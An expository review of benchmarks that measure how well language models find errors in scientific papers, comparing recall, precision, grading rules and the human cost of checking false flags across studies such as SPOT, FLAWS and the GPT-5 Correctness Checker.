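Son and colleagues collected 91 errors into a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing systems, called SPOT. They started with withdrawal notices from arXiv and comments on PubPeer, and used a language model to pick out 1,855 notices and 25,378 comments that pointed to a specific place in a paper. They then removed all papers from before 2024 and any errors that a reader could not see in the paper itself, which left 58 notices and 215 comments. Checking each case by hand and requiring that the paper's own authors had admitted the error reduced these to 83 papers.

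The benchmark excludes older papers because a model trained on a withdrawal notice can repeat it without checking the paper. This cutoff protected against the problem for the models of early 2025, but it offers less protection for later ones, whose training data may include both the notices and discussions of the benchmark.

*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) also tested models on papers withdrawn from arXiv, with automatic scoring. It proposes that models check manuscripts for critical problems instead of writing full reviews. Withdrawn papers are plentiful but make an unreliable answer key. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhang and Abernethy acknowledge that authors' withdrawal notices often fail to specify the error. It adds that many withdrawn papers never went through peer review and may contain other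 errors, which a model could find without getting credit.

For SPOT, ten models received each paper as text and images and had to list every error with its location. A reported error counted as a hit if the location was right and another model, GPT-4.1, judged that the description matched the known error. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. The precision is a lower bound because the list of known errors may be incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with a recall of 10.1%. Five of the ten models found fewer than 2% of the errors.

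The models were also inconsistent: Son and colleagues ran each one eight times and report that it rarely found the same error again. By their measure for repeated runs, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in four runs together. The total would have stayed at 18.4% if o3 had found the same errors every time, and reached about 56% if every error had had the same independent chance of discovery. The actual figure is between these, so o3 found some errors by luck and had little chance of finding others.

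The models' recall varied widely with the kind of error. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and under 5% of the errors in equations and proofs. o3's overall recall of 21.1% therefore depends on the mix of errors tested.

### A later model on some of the same errors

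Those models are now old. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) returned to some of the same papers with a newer model and a system built around it. The system specialises in mathematics and computer science. One model divides a paper into groups of pages by theme, such as theory or experiments, and assigns more computation to the harder groups. Other models each check one group closely and can refer to the whole paper. A final model merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist.

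A simpler design would run one model many times and combine the results. The Google team noted that the runs may all concentrate on the same section, and that each run adds flags that someone must check. In their example, a run lists 10 suspected errors and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. Ten runs then produce about 100 suspected errors and include a critical error once on average. If the runs are independent, there is still about a one-in-three chance that none of them finds a critical error.

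Their test used 29 errors in equations and proofs, from 26 SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science. A single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and the full tool, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In a paper on dual Banach spaces, a topic in functional analysis, the single run accepted a false claim. The tool constructed a counterexample, and the paper's main theorem failed as well.

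Jayaram and colleagues list o3's 21.1% in the same table as these results, which may exaggerate the progress. The 21.1% covers all 91 errors, including the 27 duplicated figures, none of which o3 found. On equations and proofs, o3 had already reached 62.6%, although that took four runs and covered all 37 such errors instead of 29. A fair baseline for Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably be well above 21.1%.

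The two studies also used different graders. The Google team describes the original grader as requiring exact keywords, while theirs accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error. One author checked every grade. The team warns that its numbers are "not directly comparable" with the earlier ones and credits the improvement to both the newer model and the more flexible grader.

The comparison between 55.2% and 89.7% is sounder because the errors, the underlying model and the grader were the same. But the tool uses far more computation than a single run. The table has no entry for several pooled runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tool's design rather than the extra computation.

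Jayaram and colleagues conclude that if arXiv had run a single model call on each of these papers, it would have caught more than half of the errors before submission. That is reasonable for the 29 proof errors they tested, but it assumes that the authors would have picked out the real error from whatever else the model reported. The test counted only how often the model found the known error.

### Errors planted on purpose

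A researcher can avoid the limits of admitted errors by inserting new ones into papers. Deleting a zero from a correct dose, for example, would recreate the best-known mistake in the kitchenware paper. The researcher knows exactly what is wrong and where, and no model can have read about the new error. It is also easy to produce hundreds of cases this way, usually by having a language model insert the errors.

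FLAWS, the largest of these tests, began with 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the main claims of each paper, then rewrite one or more passages to undermine each claim. The same models discarded the errors they rated too easy. Then a fresh copy of the model that had planted an error tried to find it, told only that someone had broken one of the paper's claims. If it succeeded, the researchers discarded that error as well. This left 713 cases, each a paper with one planted error. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses per paper.

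That figure reflects the filtering as well as the model's ability. GPT-5 planted 1,358 of the errors that reached the final filter. The researchers removed the 726 (53%) that it found there and kept the other 632, so the final test excluded many errors that GPT-5 could find. GPT-5 still found 30.9% of its own remaining errors in that test, because a model's answers vary from run to run and the final scoring was more lenient.

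Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, worked with Claude to plant ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them, so he replaced them with subtler ones, many of which he made by deleting text. In one paper he removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis requires, and in another he removed the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main measure. On the final set, the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30.

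A journal can use scores on planted errors to rank systems that were given the same test, but not to estimate what share of the errors in its own papers a checker would find, because the test's designer chose how hard the errors would be. Litvak also chose them evenly from 62 categories, while real authors surely make some mistakes far more often than others. He suggests weighting the results by how common each kind of error is in real papers, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

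Some planted errors are not errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. One model wrote the errors, and another removed any that looked like typing mistakes or did not make the paper wrong. The researchers checked 40 of the remaining errors and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. In FLAWS, people accepted 110 of 118 planted errors. Litvak spot-checked his 100 planted errors but did not verify all of them by hand, and he says he is somewhat uneasy about that.

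A perfect checker would ignore the invalid planted errors and so score below 100%. But using language models to plant errors may also inflate the scores. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models that write the errors and the models that look for them may detect the same kinds of mistake, while an expert might care more about mistakes that both would miss. *SciReview*, a benchmark for AI reviewers, addresses this by having specialists plant errors in texts that other experts wrote and explain each error.

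### Which kinds of error they miss

Nguyen and colleagues planted four kinds of error in papers and compared several methods of finding them. The simplest used one prompt to ask a model to review the whole paper. The most successful was OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads a paper passage by passage and checks each one against its neighbours and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. The recall figures below are for GPT-5.5 on 24 papers.

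| Kind of planted error | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local change to a formula or number | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The local changes included reversed signs, altered indices and wrong numbers. A reader can confirm most of them within a single equation, yet the models missed more than half. Such errors can be hard to find because a paper may have hundreds of formulas and only one wrong sign. The running summary barely helped with these errors, presumably because it helps a model compare distant passages, and each of these errors is confined to one place.

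Running the models without their reasoning mode may have lowered this score, because reasoning models are best at working through equations step by step. Invalid and ambiguous test cases may also have lowered it. Among the 40 cases the researchers examined, these were concentrated in numerical changes and empirical claims. The result therefore doesn't show that today's models are generally worse at mathematics than at judging experiments, and o3's results on SPOT suggest the opposite.

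Seven of Litvak's 100 errors went undetected by every system he tried, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the statement that the authors registered their plan before the study and reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader cannot rule out that they tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about this.

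An omission leaves no wrong sentence in the paper, so finding one requires knowing what the paper should contain. Litvak compares his result with AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models had to identify what someone had deleted from a document. The models did badly even when they had both the original and the edited version, whereas Litvak's systems had only the edited paper.

In medicine, reporting standards list what a paper should include. CONSORT, for example, is a checklist for reports of randomised trials. A model could go through such a list item by item instead of having to think of each item itself. The models in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) still could not reliably detect omissions or flaws in method, although they recognised items that a report covered well.

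Omissions are also hard to test. In FLAWS and in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, a model must generally identify the altered passage to score a hit, and a deleted sentence leaves no passage to quote. Benchmarks built this way will contain few pure omissions. All seven errors that the combined systems missed in Litvak's test were omissions, but he does not say how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so recall for them can't be calculated.

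### Guesses, prompts and pooling

A system that reports more suspected errors has more chances to include a known one. Xi and colleagues measured this effect by having each model rank the errors it suspected, then counting the known errors among the first one, three, six and ten.

| Model | 1 guess | 3 guesses | 6 guesses | 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
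| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

With up to ten guesses, GPT-5 found about twice as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro. With three, it was only 3.5 percentage points ahead, so the two models were nearly equal for a human who will read only the first few guesses. Gemini usually stopped after about four guesses, while GPT-5 typically made nine, which explains much of the difference at ten.

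In Litvak's test, too, the systems that found more of the planted errors tended to report more problems overall. GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors and reported 512 problems across the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. With its high-reasoning setting turned off, it reported 704 problems but found only 66 planted errors, so extra guesses do not always help. Litvak cautions against reading much into gaps of a few errors.

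Extra guesses also don't explain why GPT-5.5 scored so much higher on Litvak's errors than o3 did on SPOT. Based on its precision and recall, o3 raised roughly 300 flags per run for SPOT's 91 errors, or about three for each known error, compared with five for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 raised less than twice as many flags per known error, but its recall was more than three times as high. A better model and different errors must account for much of the difference.

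The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model finds errors. Xi and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment by Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 short papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked for errors. Later benchmarks mostly use direct requests for errors, so their results may not apply when someone asks a chatbot what it thinks of a paper.

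Reviewing a paper in passages can help a cheap model more than an expensive one. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, OpenAIReview raised the recall of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 31.0% to 55.8%, while GPT-5.5 gained 11.8 points. This brought DeepSeek-V4-Flash close to the 59.8% that GPT-5.5 achieved with a single prompt. The choice of model made a larger difference overall. With a single prompt, recall ranged from 14.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 59.8% for GPT-5.5.

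A commercial product is not necessarily better than a plain model. Reviewer3, a paid reviewing service, found 30 of Litvak's 100 errors and 26.5% of those in Nguyen and colleagues' test. It is designed to report only a few high-priority comments per paper, which limits its recall but may suit an author with little time. Refine.ink, another paid service, found 57 of Litvak's errors at a cost of about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5. But it found the most errors that no other system found.

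In two tests, pooling models' results caught more errors because different models missed different ones. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together found 91 errors, 20 more than the best of them alone, and adding the two paid services raised the total to 93. Nguyen and colleagues combined six models in OpenAIReview and raised recall from 71.6% to 83.3%.

Four runs of o3 found about twice as many SPOT errors as one run, but Litvak repeated his runs three times and found nothing new. This may be because his models, which were a year newer, were more consistent, or because models find the errors he tested either every time or never. He notes that he could have varied the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

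Recall does not measure how many findings someone would have to check when systems are pooled. The eleven systems in Litvak's results table produced 3,641 findings in total for ten papers, including duplicates. Some will be real errors by the original authors, and others will be false. Litvak did not check which are which, but a journal that wanted the pooled systems' 93% recall would have to.

### What counts as a hit

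Each benchmark needs a rule for deciding whether a flag matches a known error. Papers are long and models describe the same problem in many ways, so most researchers leave at least part of that decision to another language model.

| Test | What a hit requires | How the researchers checked the grading |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | The right location and a description of the same error | Not by the final score: a model compares the descriptions |
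| Jayaram and colleagues | A description logically equivalent to the known error | One of the authors reviewed every grade |
| Xi and colleagues | A passage that matches the erroneous text | Compared 253 decisions with human judgements |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A quotation containing the altered text and an explanation of the same error | Validated the threshold for matching quotations |
| Litvak | A finding that corresponds precisely to the planted error | Spot-checked a few cases |

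The scoring rule in FLAWS is lenient in one respect. The model only has to return the faulty passage, so it scores a hit even if it flags the right sentence for the wrong reason. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the tool directs a human reviewer to the right place, as Xi and colleagues intended, but it would be a poor test of whether the model understood the error.

The FLAWS grader applied its own rule accurately. In the 253 cases where two human judges agreed, it recognised 62 of the 63 hits and wrongly credited 6 of the 190 misses. Errors this small can't explain why one benchmark reports 39% and another 71%. Differences in grading rules might explain more of the gap, but nobody has graded the same set of answers by all five rules.

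A lenient rule also gives more undeserved credit as the number of flags grows. If a system makes 50 comments on a paper, some will concern the altered passages even if it hasn't detected the alterations. Requiring a correct explanation guards against this, but may reject a valid explanation that is worded in an unfamiliar way. Reviewing every grade, as Jayaram and colleagues did, is the safest approach, but it was practical because they had only 29 errors.

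### Comparison with human reviewers

The highest recall so far comes from *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, an October 2026 preprint by Ruslan Rust's group at the University of Southern California. It builds on a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers assessed three papers on clinical trials, unaware that the papers contained deliberate methodological errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. The reviewers reported 27% of the errors.

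Rust's group tested 15 language models, none specially trained to review medical papers. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report on the preprint, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in the 2008 papers. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest model found more than half. The average review time ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes, depending on the model.

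The models might have remembered the old papers, or discussions of the experiment, from their training data. To test this, the researchers gave the models no internet access and used 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The best recall on these trials was 99%, so memory cannot be the main explanation for the 96%.

Errors may be easier to find in clinical trials than in other research. Trials follow strict procedures, and Geekweek points out that this makes departures easier for a program to spot. A proof in pure mathematics, or a laboratory study with a new technique, has no comparable standard procedure. The result still contrasts sharply with the 2025 study of CONSORT, in which models did not reliably detect flaws in trial reports. The two tests used different models and material, so models may have improved less over that year than the contrast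 suggests.

The human figure is the less reliable part of the comparison. Nihar Shah, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who worked on FLAWS, told *Science* that the comparison is somewhat unfair because a language model will not stop looking for errors. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so a reviewer who found one fatal flaw could recommend rejection and stop reading. Some modern standards for clinical trials were also not yet in general use, so the models had guidance that many of the reviewers lacked.

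Shah's objection means that 27% is the share of errors the reviewers reported, and they may have been able to find considerably more. But even if they had noticed twice as many errors as they reported, their recall would have been only 54%, about the same as the weakest of the 15 models.

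## How many of the reported errors are real?

Recall measures only how many of the known errors a model finds. To measure precision, someone also has to judge every other flag, which is no easier when the known errors were planted. Litvak didn't measure precision in his test, but he warns that models run over many papers also report "illogical or fake errors" that the user has to argue with. Published precision figures range from 6% to about 90%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers chose the papers and judged the flags.

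### The GPT-5 Correctness Checker

Bianchi and colleagues' Correctness Checker uses two passes of GPT-5. The first lists a paper's objective mistakes, meaning those with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculated total or a claim that contradicts the reported results. The second rechecks each item, discards apparent false positives and marks the mistakes that look substantive. A smaller model then sorts the flagged items by type, and a further step suggests corrections. The process costs less than $0.50 per paper.

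They ran it on 2,500 randomly sampled machine-learning papers: 1,600 from the ICLR conference, 500 from the NeurIPS conference and 400 from the journal TMLR. It raised 4.66 flags per paper on average. At NeurIPS the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, an increase of 55%, and at ICLR it rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025.

Longer files could cause such a rise even if authors were just as careful as before. NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the main PDF only in 2024, so the later files had more text in which to find mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the NeurIPS scan on the first ten pages of each paper, which hold the main text. The number of flags still rose, as did the share of papers with a flag marked substantive, so appendices can't fully explain the rise.

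But this is a rise in flags, and the researchers give a single precision figure for all years combined. If newer papers contain more notation that confuses the checker, flags could increase without any increase in real mistakes. Papers with more equations per page also have more chances for a mistake.

To measure precision, the researchers drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one flag marked substantive. The checker had raised 316 flags in these papers. The researchers divided the papers among themselves, judged every flag and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

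The judges had built the checker themselves, so they had an interest in its success, but they published examples that readers can test. One paper gives the derivative of log(1 + e^(−μ)) as −μ/(1 + e^μ), but the numerator should be −1. At μ = 0, the printed formula gives a slope of 0, and the true slope is −1/2. The checker also flagged a 2020 paper on optimal control for relying on a ratio of two probability distributions in a case where the ratio doesn't exist. The person who judged that flag concluded that the mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

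The choice of papers is a more serious limitation. The precision test drew only from the roughly 27% of the 2,500 papers that had a flag marked substantive. These papers may contain more real mistakes than average, which would make the checker look more precise than it is on ordinary papers. But flags about serious mistakes may also be harder to get right than flags about a wrong figure number, which would make the checker look less precise.

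Most of the false flags came from unusual notation or from faulty conversion of the PDF. One paper clearly defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but the checker reported an error, probably because other papers use Z for something else. In another, the conversion dropped a square root, so a correct rate of 1/√n became 1/n. In a third, the checker misread an algorithm's indentation and attached an "else" to the wrong "if". Bianchi and colleagues found conversion errors fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanation, so a person with the original PDF could dismiss many of these flags quickly.

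To measure recall, they took five of their own papers, made three copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy, 90 in all. The checker found 60% of them, averaged over three runs. It did best on formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

The two figures together give a rough estimate of how many mistakes a paper contains. About 3.9 of the 4.66 flags per paper would be real. If those are 60% of the total, the average paper has about 6.5 objective mistakes. Neither test used a representative sample, so the true number could be quite different, but on these figures missed mistakes outnumber false flags.

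The suggested corrections were less reliable than the flags. For 240 confirmed mistakes, the checker offered 207 corrections, and the researchers accepted 157. That is 75.8% of the corrections offered and 65% of the mistakes, though their abstract gives 75.8% as the share of identified mistakes that the checker can correct.

### Almost every paper gets a flag

The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers, or 99.2%, so a journal would learn almost nothing about a paper's soundness from whether it had a flag.

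Most of these papers probably do contain a mistake, so even a perfect checker would flag nearly all of them. If 16.8% of flags are false and each is independent of the others, a paper with four flags has less than a one in a thousand chance that all of them are false.

Other models give similar results on other papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether articles from eight journals had "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B reported them in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B in over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. The answer depended much more on the model than on the journal. A manual check of some of these claims found a few wrong, others plausible, and others correct but minor, such as "increasing" written instead of "decreasing".

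Counting the flags in each paper gives a finer scale, but the count depends on the kind of paper. A long appendix of proofs has hundreds of places for a sign error, far more than a short report of one experiment, however careful the authors were. Dividing by length would help a little, but a misnumbered figure would still count as much as a false theorem.

Considerably fewer papers are flagged when only errors marked substantive are counted. The Correctness Checker marked at least one error as substantive in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers. Whether these are the papers with serious mistakes depends on how well the checker rates severity.

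### Rating severity

Bianchi and colleagues rated the 263 confirmed mistakes themselves and compared their ratings with the checker's. The checker marked 76 as substantive and the researchers marked 86, with 62 in common. The checker alone marked 14, the researchers alone marked 24, and neither marked the remaining 163.

| | Researchers: substantive | Researchers: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
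| Checker: substantive | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Checker: minor | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Total | 86 | 177 | 263 |

The two sets of ratings agree on 62 + 163 = 225 mistakes, or 85.6%. This sounds better than it is. Most of the mistakes are minor, so two raters who handed out their labels at random, in these proportions, would often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. The first step is to work out how often the random raters would agree:

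(76/263 × 86/263) + (187/263 × 177/263) = 0.094 + 0.479 = 0.573

Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most that was possible:

(0.856 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573) = 0.66

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The checker's ratings were therefore about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement with the researchers.

Someone who read only the flags marked substantive would miss 24 of the 86 serious mistakes in the table. One paper contains the false claim that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. The checker rated this error minor, but the researcher who judged it considered it substantive.

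Bianchi and colleagues report that the human judges also disagreed about which mistakes were substantive, but they give no kappa between human judges, so it is unclear whether two experts would score above 0.66. They advise caution with the exact counts of substantive mistakes.

The table also leaves out the 53 false flags. Without knowing how many of those the checker marked as substantive, one can't calculate the precision of its substantive flags. Of all 316 flags, the researchers judged 86 (27%) to be real and substantive mistakes. These papers were picked because the checker suspected a substantive mistake, so the share in ordinary papers is probably lower.

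### Flags on clean copies

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false flags and recall in the same benchmark. They used 30 preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. They kept one clean copy of each preprint and made three altered copies, most with four planted errors, for a total of 357 errors.

The errors were of four types and ranged from subtle to blatant. One subtle numerical error changed a ratio in an abstract from 0.34 to 0.35, and a blatant one changed a count of dwarf galaxies from 14 to 140. Citation errors misreported what another paper had found. The "general" type included typos and contradictions between a paper's methods and its results.

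The twelve systems included the group's own system, SKEPTHICAL, and single models given either a one-sentence prompt or a very long one. The table shows the share of planted errors that four of the systems found, and the share of their flags on the clean copies that the benchmark's judges rejected as clearly false.

| Field and system | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | False-flag share |
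|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Astrophysics** | | | | | | |
| SKEPTHICAL | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% | 8.7% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| **Machine learning** | | | | | | |
| SKEPTHICAL | 53.3% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
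| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 57.8% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 28.9% | 80.0% | 77.8% | 68.9% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 60.0% | 86.7% | 71.1% | 75.6% | 73.3% | 6.8% |

Citation errors were the hardest to find. SKEPTHICAL downloads the cited papers, which gave it a large lead in astrophysics but none in machine learning. The models seem to have more knowledge of the machine-learning literature, and a reader familiar with that field could reject more of its planted citation errors without opening the cited paper (14 of 45, against 4 of 45 in astrophysics).

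The weakest systems, two small open-weight models trained for reviewing, caught fewer than 3% of the errors in either field. Even a large model could do badly with the wrong prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11 or 12% when the prompt merely asked for a referee report.

SKEPTHICAL's computer-algebra checks contributed less to its results in mathematics than its design suggests. Its astrophysics reviews caught 31 mathematical errors, but the section written by the mathematics module identified only 7 of them. Language models reading the whole paper found most of the others, without a mechanical check to confirm them.

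False flags were rare overall. In astrophysics, the false-flag share was below 9% for every system except the two small open-weight models. In machine learning, it was below 10% for six of the remaining nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three, the single models with the long prompt.

These averages combine kinds of flag with very different rejection rates. The judges rejected only 3% of the general flags, but 30% of the mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Mathematics flags made up half of all false flags in both fields.

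The share of a system's flags that are false can rise even when it raises fewer false flags. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on the clean machine-learning papers, of which 12 (9%) were false. With the long prompt, it raised 69, of which 9 (13%) were false. The share rose because most of the flags the long prompt removed were general ones, which are rarely wrong.

A medium-length prompt, which named the four kinds of error and gave a brief example of each, increased recall at the expense of precision. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5's recall rose from 60.5% with the one-sentence prompt to 68.9% with the medium-length one, but the false-flag share rose from 8.7% to 17.1%. The long prompt gave a recall of 61.3% and a false-flag share of 3.4%. The model was the same each time, so a precision figure for GPT-5.5 means little without the prompt.

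### Judging without an answer key

A clean copy has no planted errors, but a flag on it may still identify a natural one, so someone has to check whether the flag is right. Zubeldia and colleagues used language models for most of this checking. They first used GPT-4.1 to extract the clear claims from each review and drop the tentative ones. They then used panels of models to assess the citation flags and the general flags, with the relevant papers attached. For numerical flags, GPT-4.1 wrote out the calculation to test, and ordinary code ran it.

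The mathematics flags were tested with SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module. This probably biases the results in SKEPTHICAL's favour, since a flag that passed the module during the review is likely to pass it again. Any weakness in the module would also distort the figures of 30% and 67%.

The judges could also call a flag ambiguous. Ambiguous flags count towards the total but not as false, so a false-flag share of 3% does not mean that the other 97% were real errors. The shares in the table are best read as the minimum share of flags that the judges considered false.

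The judge models agreed closely when they had an answer key. Their decisions on whether a review had found a particular planted error had pairwise correlations of 0.90 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers independently made 132 of these decisions, all for a single paper, and matched the panel on 127. The models agreed less on whether a general flag on a clean copy was real, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.58, and no person checked those verdicts. The benchmark's recall figures are therefore more reliable than its false-flag shares.

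### Why precision figures disagree

The main published figures come from different papers as well as different judges.

| Source | Flags | Who or what judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | o3 on 83 papers with admitted errors | A list of 91 admitted errors | 6.1% correct |
| Zhang and Abernethy | Gemini 2.5 Pro on 245 withdrawn papers | Two language models, which both had to agree | 35.2% correct |
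| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 checker on 60 papers with a suspected substantive mistake | The researchers themselves | 83.2% correct |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | SKEPTHICAL on 30 clean preprints | Language models, code and computer algebra | 3–4% clearly false |

Son and colleagues counted a flag as false if the error wasn't on their list of 91, even if the error was real. This rule partly explains o3's precision of 6.1%. Because o3 raised roughly 300 flags, its precision could not have exceeded about 30% even if it had found every listed error.

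It may still be close to the truth. Specialists went through the flags that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised on two of the papers and found only one real error missing from the list, a surface area given in square centimetres that should have been in square metres. Other flags looked convincing but were wrong. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an acid concentration of 0.2 M and a stated optimum of 0.006–0.016 M. The 0.2 M figure was the acid's concentration before the chemists added it to the mixture, while the optimum was for its concentration in the final mixture. Two papers are too few to estimate o3's precision, but they give little reason to think that a complete list would have raised it close to 83%.

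Judges also differ in how readily they accept flags. When Zhang and Abernethy had two models judge the same flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer version of that model accepted 70.7% and o3 accepted 39.7%, averaged over the papers. The flags that both judges accepted made up 35.2%. All five checkers scored lower when o3 was the judge. Zhang and Abernethy found that the Gemini judge often ignored an instruction to answer "no" when uncertain, which suggests its figure is too high, but they had no human verdicts to compare it with.

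Their test also shows that a checker can score well on precision by reporting few problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest precision of the five, 36.4%, when both judges had to agree. But it reported no problems in 65% of the papers, which did not lower its precision, and found only 11% of the known errors.

Some flags are easier to get right than others. Bianchi and colleagues counted any objective mistake, including a reference to panels of Figure 7 that are actually in Figure 2. A reader can confirm that at a glance. Zhang and Abernethy asked for the most critical problems in each paper, which often means judging whether a proof or an experiment works. One checker could therefore have higher precision than another only because more of its flags concern labels and typos. The Black Spatula Project claims that about 10% of its flags are wrong but gave no breakdown by severity, so its figure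 could also depend on how many of its flags were easy to get right.

Newer models explain some of the difference, since GPT-5 came after o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but two of the figures are still hard to reconcile. Mathematics flags made up 54% of the Correctness Checker's total. If 67% of those had been false, as Zubeldia and colleagues found for mathematics flags in the same field, at least 36% of all its flags would have been false, but Bianchi and colleagues rejected only 16.8%.

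The Correctness Checker may raise better mathematical flags because its second pass removes weak ones, or because many of its flags concern simple misprints in formulas. The human judges may also have applied a looser standard than the computer algebra module, or the module may have rejected correct flags that it parsed incorrectly. Having mathematicians and the module check the same set of flags would help settle this, but neither research group has done so.

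### When errors are rare

The rarer the errors, the lower the false-alarm rate that a checker needs. Suppose that a paper contains 200 statements, 2 of them wrong, and that the checker has a recall of 60%. On average it raises 1.2 true flags. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 1% of the 198 correct statements, which is 1.98 false flags:

1.2 / (1.2 + 1.98) = 38%

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises only 0.198 false flags:

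1.2 / (1.2 + 0.198) = 86%

To reach the higher figure, the checker has to leave alone 999 correct statements out of every 1,000.

The same arithmetic suggests that the Correctness Checker would be less precise on papers with fewer mistakes. In the 60 papers, it raised 53 false flags, or about 0.9 per paper, and 4.4 true flags per paper. At a recall of 60%, that implies about 7.3 real mistakes per paper. If each paper had only two mistakes, the checker would raise about 1.2 true flags per paper and still 0.9 false ones, so its precision would fall from 83% to 57%. This assumes that recall and the number of false flags per paper stay the same, which nobody has tested.

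Serious errors are even rarer. If one paper in ten contains an error that invalidates its main result, and each paper has 200 statements, there is one such error per 2,000 statements. Over those statements, a checker with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise an average of 0.6 true flags and 2 false ones, for a precision of 23%.

A second-stage check can make up for a high false-alarm rate. Starting from the 1% rate, a check that removed nine in ten of the false flags and kept all the true ones would raise precision from 38% to 86%. If it also discarded one in five true flags, precision would still be 83%, but recall would fall from 60% to 48%. Bianchi and colleagues don't report how many flags their second pass removed or how many of those were real, so we can't tell how much that pass contributed to their 83.2%.

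### Who pays for false flags

Checking flags takes far more effort than producing them. At $0.50 per paper, scanning 2,500 papers costs at most $1,250. The scan by Bianchi and colleagues produced about 11,650 flags. If an expert spent ten minutes on each, checking them all would take more than 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

A false flag may also take longer to deal with than a real one. A reader can confirm that a paper gives 500 training steps in the text and 1,000 in a table just by looking at both places, but to dismiss a false flag, the reader has to understand why the paper is right. In one of the papers that Son and colleagues had specialists examine, o3 wrongly flagged the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism as misquoted. The objection was short and barely explained, but recognising it as false took someone who knew the theory of modular forms.

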